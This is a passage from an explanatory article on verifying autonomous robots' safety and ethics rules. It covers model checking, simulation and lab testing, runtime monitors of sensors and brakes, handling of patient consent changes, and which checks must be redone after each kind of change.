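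Stating these conditions explicitly lets engineers test them. Dennis describes one such result for the robot that keeps a person from falling into a hole. The person doesn't fall in if the robot can always find a safe path to them when it believes they are in danger. Engineers can then investigate how often the robot finds a path. The researchers also used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely the person was to fall.

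Simulation can test the reasoner together with the navigation software over many runs, including collisions that would be too dangerous to stage, but the results depend on how realistically the simulator models sensor data and physics. Laboratory tests use real sensors and brakes, but engineers can run far fewer of them. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, they would need about 30,000 independent, representative encounters without a failure.

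Runtime monitors can check some of the conditions while the robot is working. A monitor could compare two distance sensors, or check that the wheels are slowing down after a stop command. The wheel check can detect a brake failure, which no proof about the agent would cover. But it detects the failure only after the failure has begun, so the robot also needs a second way to stop.

### When to check, and when to check again

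AJPF runs before deployment, so it can take far longer than would be acceptable during operation without delaying the robot's decisions. If each additional belief doubled the work, a 25-second check would take about seven hours with ten more beliefs and about ten months with twenty more. Engineers could run the seven-hour check overnight, but ten months is too long even before deployment. During flight, Ethan only has to compare the labels on a few plans. The planner that produces those plans also needs time, but the prototype used ready-made plans instead of a real planner.

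The distinction is less clear when people can change the rules during operation. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), LEGOS-SLEEC finds a conflict that arises when a patient's new consent settings take effect while the system is monitoring the patient outdoors. The new settings forbid this, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient's vital signs, so the controller gets stuck.

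Normally, a system could keep its old rules during a check, which takes about a minute. But if the patient has just withdrawn consent to tracking, the system would continue to track them against their wishes. It would be better to check every available consent setting beforehand, including what happens when the patient changes the setting in the middle of a task.

How much engineers have to check again depends on what has changed:

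| Change | Check again | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| A rule, exception or time limit | the whole rule set, and any property of the program that depends on it | tests of sensors and brakes |
| A value, rank or context | whether overlapping contexts agree, and safety properties such as evacuation in a fire | tests of sensors and brakes |
| The available plans | the planner's labels, and properties proved for fixed plans | properties proved for every combination of violated concerns |
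| The agent's program | all the properties proved about it | the consistency of the rules |
| A sensor, detection threshold or brake | perception, stopping distance and the tests of the whole machine | proofs about the reasoner, under the same conditions as before |

Even a small edit to one rule requires a check of the whole set. Suppose the dressing robot must signal as soon as a dressed user asks it to open the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Feng and colleagues point out that a separate rule to open them within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant, so an editor might reasonably delete it. If somebody later changes the 20 minutes to 40, the robot may take longer than the deleted rule allowed. The edited rule is consistent with the others, so the checker will find the problem only if someone has recorded the 30-minute limit as a requirement.
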